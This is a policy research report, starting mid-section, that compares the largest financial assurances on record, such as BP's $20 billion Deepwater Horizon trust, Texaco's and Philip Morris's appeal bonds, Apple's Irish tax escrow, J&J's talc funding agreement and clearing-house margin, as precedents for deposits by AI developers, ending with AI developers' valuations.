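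Japan had much less money ready. Its law made the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit but required only ¥120 billion of cover, which Hanson's draft puts at about $1.1 billion. Unlimited liability did little for victims, because TEPCO could not pay its bills without going out of business.

The Japanese state therefore advanced the money. In 2011 it created a public corporation and gave it special government bonds, which the corporation cashes when TEPCO needs funds for compensation. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities repay the corporation through yearly contributions over several decades, and the government pays the interest. In 2012 the state also invested ¥1 trillion in TEPCO and took control of it.

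TEPCO has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation. That is about $91 billion at the early 2021 exchange rate of roughly ¥110 to the dollar, or about $67 billion at ¥150. The Congressional Research Service cites a figure close to $91 billion.

Japan's arrangement resembles retrospective premiums in that the rest of the industry helps to pay after an accident. But the state lent the money so that compensation didn't have to wait for the other utilities' contributions, which they had to make while most of their own reactors were shut down for safety checks. Members of a US pool might also have to contribute while their reactors were shut down if the NRC closed similar reactors after an accident.

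The American pool is still large by international standards. Hanson's draft puts the private money available after an accident at $786 million in France, which then had 56 reactors, and $48 million in China.

### Pools for wildfires and ships

California set up its Wildfire Fund in 2019, after the utility PG&E went bankrupt facing claims for fires that its power lines had started. PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric take part. The fund was to have about $21 billion for claims, half from the utilities' shareholders and half from a charge on customers' bills.

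Unlike nuclear owners, the utilities had to pay much of this in advance. They contributed $7.5 billion at the start, including about $4.8 billion from PG&E, and agreed to add $300 million a year for ten years. Each utility covers roughly the first $1 billion of a year's claims from its own insurance or other resources, and the fund pays claims above that. If regulators find that the utility acted imprudently, it must repay the fund, up to a cap that depends on the size of its network. Having to repay the fund gives a utility more reason to be careful than an equal share of everyone's losses would.

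Even a fund of this size can run short after one event. The Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in January 2025 threatened to use up much of the money, and later that year California approved a further $18 billion, again split between shareholders and customers. Those contributions run until 2045, so most of the extra money, too, has yet to be collected.

Shipowners around the world pool their liability through the International Group of P&I (protection and indemnity) Clubs. Its 12 mutual insurers together cover about 90% of ocean-going tonnage against claims for pollution, injuries, wrecks and collisions. Owners fund their clubs through yearly premiums, known as calls, and a club can charge them more if claims are high.

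In the 2025 insurance year, each club paid the first $10 million of a claim, and the clubs shared the next $90 million. Their joint reinsurance covered most of the rest up to about $3.1 billion, though cover for oil pollution stopped at $1 billion. The insurance available for one ship is therefore about six times what private insurers offer for a nuclear site. For larger claims, the clubs too rely on a promise from all their members to pay extra contributions, up to a limit based on the size of their ships.

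## What did BP post and pay after Deepwater Horizon?

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil poured from the well for almost three months. Within two months of the explosion, BP, which operated the well, promised to put $20 billion in a trust for people harmed by the spill. The spill has since cost BP more than $65 billion. Before the accident, the most that US law required any offshore oil company to prove it could pay was $150 million.

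### What the law required before the spill

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the companies responsible for a spill in US waters are strictly liable for the clean-up and for damages, such as lost income and harm to the coast (Congressional Research Service, *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*). Any one of them may have to pay the whole bill if the others cannot.

The Act limits liability for damages, and in 2010 the limit for an offshore well was $75 million. The Act does not limit what the company owes for clean-up, and the limit on damages does not apply if the company was grossly negligent. States can add liability under their own laws.

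The Act also requires operators to prove in advance that they can pay. In federal waters, according to a table from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), an operator must show $35 million if the worst spill it could cause is 35,000 barrels or less. The amount rises in steps to $150 million for anything above 105,000 barrels. Claims Journal's *BP’s $7.8B Deal May Speed Payments for U.S. Spill* (2012) puts the BP spill at 4.9 million barrels, about 47 times the threshold for the top amount. An operator with strong enough finances can use them as proof, so a company as rich as BP did not need to post even the $150 million.

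If the responsible company does not pay, victims can claim from the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a tax on oil. In 2010 the fund could spend no more than $1 billion on one spill. After the accident, the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues* warned that even with a higher limit, the fund might not hold enough money for a catastrophic spill.

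### How the trust came about

No statute entitled the government to demand a $20 billion trust from BP. President Obama said in a televised speech on 15 June 2010 that he would tell BP's chairman to set aside whatever was needed. BP's executives met him the next day and agreed to the fund. They had strong reasons to do so, because BP needed federal leases and permits to keep drilling in the Gulf, it faced a criminal investigation, and its share price was collapsing. BP also gave up the $75 million limit on damages.

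BP deposited the $20 billion in installments, and it might have owed more than that amount. According to *BP Says It Paid $11.2 Bil. on Gulf Oil Spill Claims*, the company planned to deposit $3 billion in the third quarter of 2010, $2 billion in the fourth, and $1.25 billion in each later quarter, finishing at the end of 2013. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that BP made the first deposit in August, ahead of schedule. BP completed the funding in 2012.

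BP offered security for its remaining instalments. In June it temporarily set aside US assets worth $20 billion. By October, Claims Journal (2010) reported, it had pledged an "overriding royalty interest" in its oil and gas production from Thunder Horse, Atlantis, Mad Dog and several other Gulf fields. An overriding royalty is a share of a field's production, free of production costs, and the trust could collect from it if BP stopped paying.

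This security was weaker than cash or a bank's letter of credit because its value depended on the oil price and on BP continuing to produce in the waters where the accident had happened. A second blowout or a government order to stop production could have damaged BP's finances and the security at the same time. The pledge also gave the government a reason to keep BP's fields running, since compensation for Gulf residents partly depended on them.

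The cash was better protected. A BP subsidiary gave the money to three trustees under the trust agreement, BP's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Trust* (2010). They were former federal judge John S. Martin Jr., Kent D. Syverud, and a company owned by Citigroup. A separate body, the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, assessed claims from individuals and businesses. BP told the US securities regulator that it had no role in deciding which of those claims the trust paid.

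The trust could pay individuals, businesses, and state and local governments, and it could pay to restore natural resources. It could not pay fines or penalties, so BP could not use the trust to settle with prosecutors.

### How BP raised the money

BP suspended its dividend, cut its investment budget and sold assets. NZ Herald reported that BP resumed the dividend in early 2011 at 7 cents a share, about half its earlier level. BP's 2010 accounts imply that it had about 18.8 billion shares, so each quarterly dividend before the suspension had cost about $2.6 billion. Skipping three saved almost $8 billion.

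BP raised far more by selling assets. It first planned to sell $10 billion of them, but later increased the target to $38 billion and reached it a year early, according to IndustryWeek. The sales also reduced BP's oil and gas output, so shareholders gave up future income as well as dividends.

BP's market value fell by more than half after the spill. Its New York-traded shares, each representing six ordinary shares, closed at $60.48 on the day of the explosion and at a low of $27.02 on 25 June. At those prices, and assuming the same share count on both dates, BP's value fell from about $189 billion to about $85 billion. The $20 billion trust equalled about 11% of the company's value before the spill and 24% of its value at the low. For an AI developer valued at $1 trillion, 11% would be $110 billion.

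BP's shares hit their low nine days after it agreed to the trust, so the promise did not immediately reassure investors. The fall of about $104 billion in market value was much larger than the eventual total bill. A company that had to sell new shares at that point would have got a very poor price.

### The total bill

BP's 2017 annual report has the most detailed recent breakdown of the spill costs, covering all those charged to its accounts up to the end of that year.

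| Cost | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Spill response, mainly clean-up | 14.3 |
| Environmental costs, mainly damage to natural resources | 8.5 |
| Litigation and claims | 41.8 |
| Clean Water Act penalties | 4.1 |
| Other costs | 1.3 |
| Finance costs | 1.5 |
| Less: settlements from other companies | −5.7 |
| Total before tax | 65.8 |

In its 2019 report, BP added $714 million for 2018 and $319 million for 2019, before interest and tax. This brings the total to about $66.8 billion.

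Private claims make up much of the largest item, litigation and claims. In March 2012 BP settled with a committee representing fishermen, hotel and restaurant owners, property owners and others, at an estimated cost of $7.8 billion. The settlement did not fix the total, and by the end of 2017 its administrators had awarded $14.2 billion for economic losses and property damage. BP had paid $11.2 billion of this, and much of the rest was under appeal. The item also includes claims by people who opted out of the settlement, a shareholder lawsuit and legal costs.

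The criminal case cost BP about $4 billion. BP agreed to terms with the Department of Justice in 2012, and City AM's *BP given new $34bn bill for Gulf oil spill* reported in early 2013 that a court had approved them. BP could pay in instalments, and at the end of 2017 it still owed $1.2 billion, due in 2018.

The largest settlement came in 2015, with the federal government and the five Gulf states. CSP Daily News reported an initial agreement in July worth up to $18.7 billion over 18 years. Figures from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA, and the Department of the Interior give the parts of the final version, which add up to $20.8 billion:

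- $5.5 billion in penalties under the Clean Water Act;
- $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, including $1 billion that BP had already committed;
- $700 million for natural resource damage that came to light later;
- $5.9 billion for the economic losses of state and local governments;
- $600 million for other claims.

The settlement followed a trial in which, according to the Department of the Interior's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*, the government proved that BP's gross negligence had caused the spill. Even so, the states and local governments accepted far less than the roughly $34 billion they had claimed by early 2013. BP said that figure rested on a "seriously flawed" method.

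The long payment period made the settlement cheaper for BP, which has 15 years to pay the Clean Water Act penalty and 18 years to pay the states. BP records the $5.5 billion penalty in its accounts as a cost of $4.1 billion because money due years from now is worth less today, even though BP owes some interest on the unpaid balance.

Tax relief reduced BP's cost further. In July 2016, BP (2016) put the total at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax. Taxpayers therefore bore about $17.6 billion, or 29%, through lower tax receipts. A US corporate tax cut in 2017 then reduced the value of BP's remaining deductions by about $3 billion.

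BP's estimate of what the spill would cost it rose for years. It recorded a charge of about $41 billion for 2010, after engineers had sealed the well. The total was $42.2 billion at the end of 2012 and later rose by more than half. BP had left out some claims because it could not yet estimate them reliably. Since BP underestimated the cost by this much after the accident, a regulator setting a deposit before one should expect much larger errors.

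### What was posted, promised and paid

The trust never held $20 billion at one time, because it was paying claims while BP was still funding it. According to BP's 2016 annual report, costs charged to the trust reached $20 billion in 2014, and the trust's cash ran out in the first half of 2016. BP then paid claims directly, including $3.2 billion to court-supervised settlement funds that year.

The table covers the period from before the accident to the end of 2025. The last two totals for money paid are estimates, calculated as the costs BP had recorded minus what it still owed. Both are net of other companies' contributions.

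| Date | Posted | Promised or owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spill | Possibly nothing; BP could vouch for itself | Proof that it could pay up to $150 million | Nothing |
| 16 June 2010 | No cash in the trust | $20 billion | Early clean-up costs and claims |
| October 2010 | $3 billion deposited | $17 billion, secured on Gulf production | $11.2 billion spent on the spill |
| End of 2012 | $20 billion deposited, less claims already paid | The $4 billion criminal settlement and unresolved claims | Most of the $14.3 billion response, plus claims |
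| End of 2016 | Nothing left in the trust | About $19 billion | About $44 billion |
| End of 2025 | Nothing left in the trust | About $7.3 billion | About $60 billion |

If BP had gone bankrupt in October 2010, victims could have relied on $3 billion, less whatever the trust had already paid out, and on the pledged royalties. They would have had to compete with BP's other creditors for anything more.

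The 2015 settlement is also a promise, backed by guarantees from BP's parent companies, according to NOAA. BP paid $1.2 billion towards the spill in 2025, according to its annual report for that year. It has seven or eight years of payments left under the settlement, so it will finish more than two decades after the accident.

### Why BP could pay

While it was paying for the spill, BP earned almost $60 billion in underlying profit, which excludes the spill's cost, in just three years: $20.5 billion in 2010, $21.7 billion in 2011 and $17.6 billion in 2012. In its published accounts, BP went from a profit of $16.8 billion in 2009 to a loss of $3.3 billion in 2010 because it recorded about $41 billion of spill costs that year, long before it had to pay most of the money.

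The accident also did little physical damage to BP's business. BP lost a well, but the rig belonged to a contractor, Transocean. BP's other fields, refineries and petrol stations kept working. People kept buying oil, and other companies bought the assets that BP sold. An AI developer might be in a worse position if a disaster forced it to withdraw the model that earned most of its revenue.

BP also had years to pay. In 2016, one of the most expensive later years, it paid $7.1 billion before tax for the spill, a heavy cost but one that a company of its size could afford. If a court had ordered it to pay $60 billion at once in June 2010, when its shares were worth only $85 billion in total, it might well have failed. Victims probably got more money in the end because BP paid in instalments, although some waited years for it.

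### If a smaller company had operated the well

If an operator worth $2 billion had caused the same spill, the $14.3 billion response would have cost about seven times the company's worth, before any claims for lost jobs or polluted beaches. The company would have been judgment-proof, and its promise to fund a trust would have been worth little. Any partners in the well could have become liable for the rest, but they might also have been small.

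Private victims would have done especially badly. Unless they could show gross negligence or another exception to the liability limit, they could have claimed at most $75 million in damages, from a company that was already bankrupt. The federal fund could have added at most $1 billion, which would also have had to cover clean-up. These two amounts together are less than 8% of the $14.2 billion that BP's private settlement had awarded by the end of 2017.

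This case is realistic because most operators in US federal waters are small businesses, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026). The BP trust is therefore poor evidence that the system worked. The well happened to belong to one of the few companies that could pay, and the government had enough influence over BP to make it promise the money.

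### What offshore rules require now

After the spill, Congress considered raising both the limit on damages and the amount operators must prove they can pay. The limit has since risen only with inflation, from $75 million to $133.65 million (BOEM, 2014) and then to about $168 million (BOEM, 2023). The most an operator must prove it can pay for a well is still $150 million, about 0.2% of what the spill cost BP.

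A much higher requirement would protect victims better, but Shavell's objection to minimum asset rules would be especially strong, because so many companies in the industry are small.

The government has sought more assurance for removing old wells and platforms. In 2024 BOEM issued a rule that would have made companies provide about $6.9 billion of extra assurance for this work, about $6 billion of it from small businesses. Like the nuclear decommissioning funds, this money would not compensate the victims of an accident.

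The Trump administration now wants to loosen the rule. BOEM proposed a replacement in *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (March 2026) and took comments until 15 May. The law firm Bracewell (2026) explains that the proposal would accept lower credit ratings, use lower estimates of removal costs, and give more weight to the finances of a site's previous owners, who can remain liable for removing what they built.

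The government expects the change to save the industry about $484 million a year. If most of that is the cost of bonds, companies would have been paying about 7% of the sum secured each year, compared with roughly 0.2% for liability insurance on a nuclear site. The bonds cost more partly because old platforms will certainly need removing, while a nuclear accident will probably never happen. They also cost more because many of the operators have weak finances, and those operators are the most likely to leave the public to pay for the removal.

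## Which sum is the largest ever posted?

The largest sum on record is the collateral that traders deposit against losses on their open trades. Clearing houses worldwide held about $2.1 trillion of it in mid-2026, roughly a hundred times the BP trust. But the money comes from many firms, covers only a few days' losses, and goes back to the firms when their trades end.

The largest assurance posted by a single company is harder to identify, because the candidates secure very different things, from payment of a tax bill to the dismantling of reactors. Some of the most famous figures were only promises, or bonds that nobody posted.

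### Appeal bonds

A company that loses a lawsuit in the United States can appeal, but the winner can usually start seizing the company's property in the meantime. To prevent that, the company posts an appeal bond, which lawyers call a supersedeas bond. It guarantees that the winner will be paid if the appeal fails, even if the company goes bankrupt or moves its assets out of reach during the appeal, which can take years. Traditionally, the bond had to cover the whole judgment plus interest and costs.

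An appeal bond covers damages that a court has already set, so nobody has to estimate the harm. Appeal bonds therefore show what happens when the law demands full security for a very large sum.

In January 1984 the oil companies Getty and Pennzoil announced a merger agreement. A few days later Texaco, then the third-largest US oil company, made its own deal to buy Getty. A Texas jury found that Texaco had knowingly interfered with Pennzoil's agreement. It awarded Pennzoil $7.53 billion in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages, according to *Texaco Inc v. Pennzoil Company*, a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court in New York.

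Texas law required a bond of more than $13 billion, and the US Supreme Court later wrote that Texaco clearly could not have posted it. Before Pennzoil had seized anything, Texaco's share price dropped, rating agencies downgraded its debt, and suppliers refused to sell it crude oil on the usual terms.

Texaco asked a federal court in New York to lift the Texas requirement. In January 1986 Judge Charles Brieant threw it out as "absurd" and asked for $1 billion instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Texaco Posts Pennzoil Suit Appeal Bond* reports that Texaco's lawyers deposited 65 million shares of Texaco's Canadian subsidiary. Pennzoil's security was therefore about 8% of what Texas law required, and it was held in shares that might have lost value if Texaco's business had collapsed.

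A Texas appeals court cut the judgment to $8.5 billion in February 1987, but interest brought the debt back to nearly $11 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Texaco told to seek Texas-style justice*. In April the Supreme Court ruled that Texaco should have taken its complaint to the Texas courts. Texaco lost its federal protection and filed for bankruptcy that month. Bankruptcy stops creditors from collecting, so it gave Texaco the same delay a bond would have. Texaco later settled with Pennzoil for $3 billion, less than a third of the jury's award.

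### The Philip Morris bond

In March 2003 Judge Nicholas Byron of Madison County, Illinois, ordered Philip Morris USA to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers into believing that "light" cigarettes were less harmful. The case included 1.14 million people, according to ABA Journal's *More than Five Years After Reversed $10.1 Billion Judgment, Illinois Tobacco Case*, so the award came to about $8,900 each, including lawyers' fees.

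Byron first set the appeal bond at $12 billion, and Philip Morris said this would bankrupt it. Unusually, US states sided with the company, which was making yearly payments to them under a 1998 settlement over the costs of smoking. State officials worried about losing this money, according to Convenience Store News' *Ill. High Court to Hear Philip Morris Appeal*. The bond also hurt the credit rating of Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, which cancelled a planned share buyback.

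On 14 April Byron reduced the requirement. Philip Morris USA's *Appeal Bond* (2003) lists what the company pledged:

- a $6 billion note, which is a written promise to repay a loan;
- the interest on the note, $420 million a year from October 2003;
- $800 million in cash.

The cash was due in four quarterly instalments of $200 million, starting in September 2003, according to Altria's *Illinois Court Reduces $12 Billion Bond* (2003). If both companies paid on schedule, the escrow account would have received about $1.85 billion by the end of 2005, including five half-yearly interest payments.

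Philip Morris had lent Altria the $6 billion the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*, so the note recorded a debt within the group. The note still helped the smokers, because it would have let them collect from Altria, which was not otherwise liable for the judgment. But it was closer to a parent guarantee than to a deposit from outside the group.

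The smokers' lawyers wanted much more, $14.64 billion in cash or surety bonds. An Illinois appeals court agreed that Byron had no power to change the amount, according to Convenience Store News' *Illinois Panel Calls for Reconsideration of Philip Morris Decision*. The Illinois Supreme Court then restored the smaller bond. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris* reported that Altria's shares rose 8.7% in after-hours trading that day.

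In December 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the verdict. The smokers tried to revive the case, and a lower court reinstated the judgment, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in November 2015, according to a statement by Altria (2015). If Byron had insisted on the full $12 billion, Philip Morris might have gone bankrupt over a judgment that was later reversed. Judges who reduce these bonds risk the winner not being paid in full, but a full bond can permanently damage a company that turns out to owe nothing.

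### State caps

Legislators have mostly sided with the losing party. Texas now leaves punitive damages out of the calculation and caps the bond at half the losing party's net worth or $25 million, whichever is lower. A court can still forbid that party to hide or give away its assets. Many other states also have caps, and some wrote them specifically for tobacco companies.

With the Texas cap, Texaco would have had to post at most $25 million, about 0.2% of the jury's award. An AI developer that lost a $10 billion case in a Texas court could also appeal after posting $25 million. The winner would then depend on the developer staying solvent throughout the appeal, which could take years. Caps reduce bonds most when judgments are largest, so a state with a cap is unlikely to produce a new record for appeal bonds.

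### How large can a surety bond be?

Texaco and Philip Morris would also have struggled to find insurers willing to guarantee the full amounts. The US Treasury lists the insurers whose bonds the federal government accepts and gives each one an underwriting limit for any single bond, set at 10% of the insurer's capital (Federal Register, 2022). It calculates the limit each year from the insurer's policyholders' surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities, with some adjustments.

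In July 2024, the US Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* showed limits of about $2.3 billion for State Farm Fire and Casualty, $814 million for Travelers Casualty and Surety, and $521,000 for Surety Bonding Company of America. A $13 billion bond like Texaco's would need six insurers with State Farm's limit or 16 with Travelers'.

The US Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026) lets an insurer write a bond above its limit if it protects the excess. With co-insurance, several insurers sign the bond and each takes a share. With reinsurance, one insurer writes the whole bond and pays others to take part of the risk. For bonds that protect the federal government, the reinsurers must also hold a Treasury certificate. Insurers report their excess risks to the Treasury every quarter. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.202 Acceptability of corporate sureties* (2026) lets a federal contracting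 officer accept a bond above the limit only on certain conditions.

So there is no legal maximum, and in principle enough insurers could guarantee $20 billion. But adding up the limits on the Treasury's list would overstate the capacity. At least 12 of the insurers belong to the Travelers group. Their limits total about $2.75 billion, but splitting a bond among them would leave most of the risk within one group. State Farm Fire mainly insures homes, and its limit shows only what the Treasury would allow it to write.

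Insurers also have a commercial reason to refuse. An AI disaster bad enough to trigger a $20 billion bond might leave the developer with nothing to repay them. They would probably ask for collateral before issuing the bond, and the developer would then have to put up much of the money itself.

### Apple's escrow account

Apple put up far more cash than Texaco or Philip Morris, and could easily afford to. In August 2016 the European Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid through favourable tax treatment, and ordered Ireland to recover the money. The Irish tax authority calculated the bill at €13.1 billion plus €1.2 billion in interest, according to *Winding up of the Ireland Apple Escrow Fund*, a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General.

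Ireland and Apple both appealed. While the appeals were pending, Apple transferred the whole €14.3 billion to an escrow fund, which neither side could spend. Apple and the Irish finance minister decided together how to invest it. The deposit was worth $16.6 billion at the September 2018 exchange rate of about $1.16 to the euro. That was less than 2% of Apple's market value, then about $1 trillion, whereas BP's trust was 11% of BP's market value before the spill.

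The escrow deed allowed for other countries to claim tax on the same profits, and the fund paid out €455 million for this reason in 2019 and 2021, according to a parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2025). After the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Apple on 10 September 2024, the fund transferred the rest to Ireland between October 2024 and January 2025.

Ireland received almost €14.25 billion. The Irish Times' *Apple’s €14bn escrow account wound down* (2025) reports investment gains of €470 million in the last 16 months and €400 million in the year before. If these figures are right, the fund must have lost nearly €0.5 billion in its earlier years.

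The escrow worked well for Ireland, which had the money within five months of the judgment and would have had a claim on the fund even if Apple had gone bankrupt. But the escrow secured a debt that the tax authority had already calculated, not an uncertain harm.

### A promise of $61.5 billion

Johnson & Johnson (J&J), the American healthcare company, promised a much larger sum, up to $61.5 billion. Thousands of people had claimed that its talc baby powder gave them cancer. In 2021 J&J moved these liabilities into a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy so that a single court could deal with the claims, a manoeuvre lawyers call the "Texas two-step". J&J and another of its subsidiaries promised LTL the money to show that J&J wasn't abandoning the claimants.

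In January 2023 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit dismissed the bankruptcy because the promised money meant LTL was not in financial distress. The court described the funding agreement as "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract", Reorg (2023) reported. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Third Circuit Reverses and Dismisses J&J’s ‘Baby Powder’ Chapter 11 Case*, Judge Thomas Ambro noted that J&J had $400 billion in equity value, a AAA credit rating, and $31 billion in cash and easily sold securities.

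J&J could therefore have paid about half of the $61.5 billion from money on hand and would have had to borrow or sell assets to raise the rest. The court had good reason to think a company worth $400 billion could do so.

Hours after the case was dismissed, LTL replaced the agreement with one backed only by its direct parent, a J&J holding company. The new agreement was worth about $30 billion, less than half as much as the old one. According to the Third Circuit's later opinion, LTL's chief legal officer admitted that they had reduced the amount to answer the court's objection. The court took this to mean that they had done it to put LTL into financial distress. LTL filed for bankruptcy again, but that case was also dismissed, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in July 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *J&J’s Second Bankruptcy Dismissal Upheld by Third Circuit* (2024) reported.

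J&J and its subsidiaries were able to remove more than $30 billion of backing in an afternoon because they could rewrite the agreement among themselves. They could not have done this with an irrevocable letter of credit from a bank. An AI developer's promise to support a subsidiary financially would need a similar safeguard, such as making the regulator a party that must consent to any change.

### Initial margin

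The trillions in financial markets are collateral that traders must routinely post. Most large derivatives exchanges use a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of each trade and pays if one of them defaults. To protect itself, the clearing house requires both sides to deposit this collateral, called initial margin.

The *PQD Quarterly Trends Report* (2026) from CCP Global, the clearing houses' trade association, covers 63 clearing houses. In the second quarter of 2026, they required $1,692 billion of initial margin and held $2,121 billion, because many firms post more than they have to. The amount required rose by 6.9% in three months.

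Traders also post margin on contracts that do not go through a clearing house. The ISDA Margin Survey (2026), by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, found that the firms with the largest positions had collected $524.7 billion of initial margin on these contracts at the end of 2025, up 21.7% in a year. Adding this to the clearing houses' total gives about $2.6 trillion, although the dates differ by six months. The survey also reports $423.5 billion for interest-rate and credit swaps that go through clearing houses, but CCP Global's total already includes most or all of that.

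Exchange-traded contracts account for much of the recent growth. Clarus' *Record Q1 2026 CCP IM disclosures* reports $697 billion of margin for these contracts at ten selected clearing houses on 31 March 2026, 36% more than a year earlier.

### Why margin can be so large

Suppose a trader agrees to buy $1 million of oil in three months and deposits $80,000. If the oil price falls by 1% the next day, the trader must pay $10,000 that day. This daily payment is called variation margin, and clearing houses collected an average of $52 billion of it each business day in the second quarter of 2026. If the trader stops paying, the clearing house takes over the contract and sells it. The $80,000 only has to cover the fall in price between the last payment and the sale, which are usually a few days apart.

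The trader gets the deposit back when the contract ends, and may earn a return on it in the meantime. Cash makes up about 29% of the initial margin that clearing houses hold, government bonds 44% and shares 19%. Firms would often have owned the bonds and shares anyway. A firm that posts a deposit gives up the use of its assets only temporarily, so banks can post sums that would ruin them if they were fines.

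For contracts outside clearing houses, margin rules require collateral to stay protected if the firm that receives it goes bankrupt, a feature that would suit an AI developer's deposit. Securities held by a custodian meet this condition more easily than cash, which could be lost if the custodian failed. In ISDA's survey, cash was only 1.6% of the initial margin that firms collected under these rules.

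### Why it is a weak model for rare disasters

Clearing houses calculate margin from extensive data on price movements. The international standard requires margin to cover at least 99% of the losses in their tests. In the second quarter of 2026 they averaged 99.85%, which means losses exceeded the margin in roughly one test in 670. That is a good record for daily price changes, but it provides little evidence about an accident that might happen once in 10,000 years, or about a technology that has never caused one.

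A clearing house can also limit its loss by selling a defaulter's contracts within days. An AI developer could not sell off its responsibility for a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, and the damage might continue for years. The danger would have had no daily market price, and the developer would not have had to pay as the danger grew.

Clearing houses' default funds are a closer precedent. Every member pays into the fund in advance. If a member defaults, the clearing house first uses that member's margin and fund contribution, then the other members' contributions. This resembles the US nuclear accident pool, except that the members have already paid. Clearing houses held $248 billion in default funds in the second quarter of 2026, about 16 times what nuclear owners have promised. But members share these losses because they all depend on the same clearing house and it can see how much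 risk each takes. AI developers have no such relationship with one another.

### The record holders

Initial margin is clearly the largest sum that many companies have posted. For a single company, the answer depends on what counts as posting.

If money still on a company's own balance sheet counts, the largest sum is EDF's assets for dismantling French reactors, roughly €40 billion as inferred from their returns. The largest fund held outside the company is the UK Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which has £20.7 billion for EDF Energy's stations, though most of that is lent to the British state. Constellation's trusts come next with $20.5 billion, but electricity customers supplied much of it. BP put $20 billion of its own money into a trust, though the trust was paying claims while BP was still funding it. Excluding margin, Apple's €14.3 billion is probably the most of its own money that any one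 company has held in an outside account at one time.

A bank may have posted more. The 31 firms in ISDA's survey had posted $405.1 billion of initial margin on contracts outside clearing houses, an average of $13 billion each. The largest banks probably posted well above that, but ISDA does not publish figures for individual firms. Nobody keeps a register of financial assurances, so some company may have made a larger deposit.

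Sums posted against uncertain harm to outsiders are much smaller. The largest in this report that a single company paid in advance is PG&E's $4.8 billion contribution to California's Wildfire Fund, made just after the company went bankrupt over earlier fires. That contribution is the closest precedent for a deposit against an AI catastrophe.

J&J made the largest promise by a single company, $61.5 billion, but it lasted less than two years. The largest promise by a group of companies is California's further $18 billion for wildfires, though electricity customers owe half of it. The largest sum that a group of companies would pay entirely by itself is the nuclear owners' $15.8 billion.

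TEPCO has paid the most compensation of any single company here, with money that the Japanese state advanced. BP has paid the most from its own resources. In their 1998 settlement with the US states, cigarette makers together agreed to pay over $200 billion across 25 years, more than either company has paid.

The table ranks the cases within each category by approximate dollar value.

| Category | Case | Sum | What it covers |
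|---|---|---|---|
| Many companies, posted | Initial margin at clearing houses, mid-2026 | $2,121 billion | A few days' trading losses |
| | Initial margin outside clearing houses, end of 2025 | $525 billion | A few days' trading losses |
| | Clearing houses' default funds, mid-2026 | $248 billion | Members' defaults |
| | US nuclear decommissioning funds, end of 2024 | $95.5 billion | Known cost |
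| | German utilities' transfer to KENFO, 2017 | €24 billion | Known cost |
| | US coal mine assurances, including some self-bonds | $10.2 billion | Known cost |
| | California Wildfire Fund, first contributions | $7.5 billion | Uncertain harm |
| Many companies, promised | California's further wildfire contributions, half from customers | $18 billion | Uncertain harm |
| | US nuclear owners' retrospective premiums, with surcharge | $15.8 billion | Uncertain harm |
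| | US coal companies' self-bonds | $3.9 billion | Known cost |
| Many companies, paid | US tobacco settlement of 1998, over 25 years | More than $200 billion | Past harm |
| One company, posted | EDF's dedicated assets, 2026 | Roughly €40 billion | Known cost |
| | UK Nuclear Liabilities Fund, for EDF Energy's stations | £20.7 billion, mostly lent to the state | Known cost |
| | Constellation's decommissioning funds, 2026 | $20.5 billion | Known cost |
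| | BP's trust, filled in instalments | $20 billion | Past harm |
| | Apple's escrow fund | €14.3 billion | Disputed tax |
| | Average firm in ISDA's survey | $13 billion | A few days' trading losses |
| | Philip Morris's appeal bond | $6.8 billion, including $6 billion owed by its parent | Court judgment |
| | PG&E's first payment to the Wildfire Fund | $4.8 billion | Uncertain harm |
| | Shipowner's liability insurance, per ship | About $3.1 billion | Uncertain harm |
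| | Texaco's shares in its Canadian subsidiary | Just over $1 billion | Court judgment |
| | Nuclear liability insurance, per site | $500 million | Uncertain harm |
| One company, promised | J&J's funding agreement | $61.5 billion, later about $30 billion | Past harm |
| One company, paid | TEPCO, with state money | More than ¥10 trillion ($67–91 billion) | Past harm |
| | BP, by the end of 2025 | About $60 billion | Past harm |

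## What are frontier AI developers worth, and how much cash do they hold?

The two largest independent AI developers are each worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026, had a market value of about $1.63 trillion on 3 December. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic probably has close to $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, but has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. OpenAI is private and does not publish its cash balance.

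### Valuations since 2024

A private company gets a new valuation when investors buy shares in it. The valuation is the price they pay per share multiplied by the number of shares, and it usually includes the new money and any shares promised to staff. The investors may buy only a tiny part of the company. For example, the first $11 billion OpenAI raised in November 2026 was less than 1% of its valuation.

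In the table, "announced" means the company or its owner published the figure, and "reported" means journalists got it from unnamed sources or unpublished documents.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $157 billion | Announced |
| | March 2025 | $300 billion | Announced |
| | October 2025 | $500 billion | Reported, from a sale of employees' shares |
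| | March 2026 | $852 billion | Announced |
| | November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Reported |
| Anthropic | Early 2024 | About $18 billion | Reported |
| | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Announced |
| | September 2025 | $183 billion | Announced |
| | February 2026 | $380 billion | Announced |
| | May 2026 | $965 billion | Announced |
| | 18 November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion, fully diluted | Offer price of its shares |
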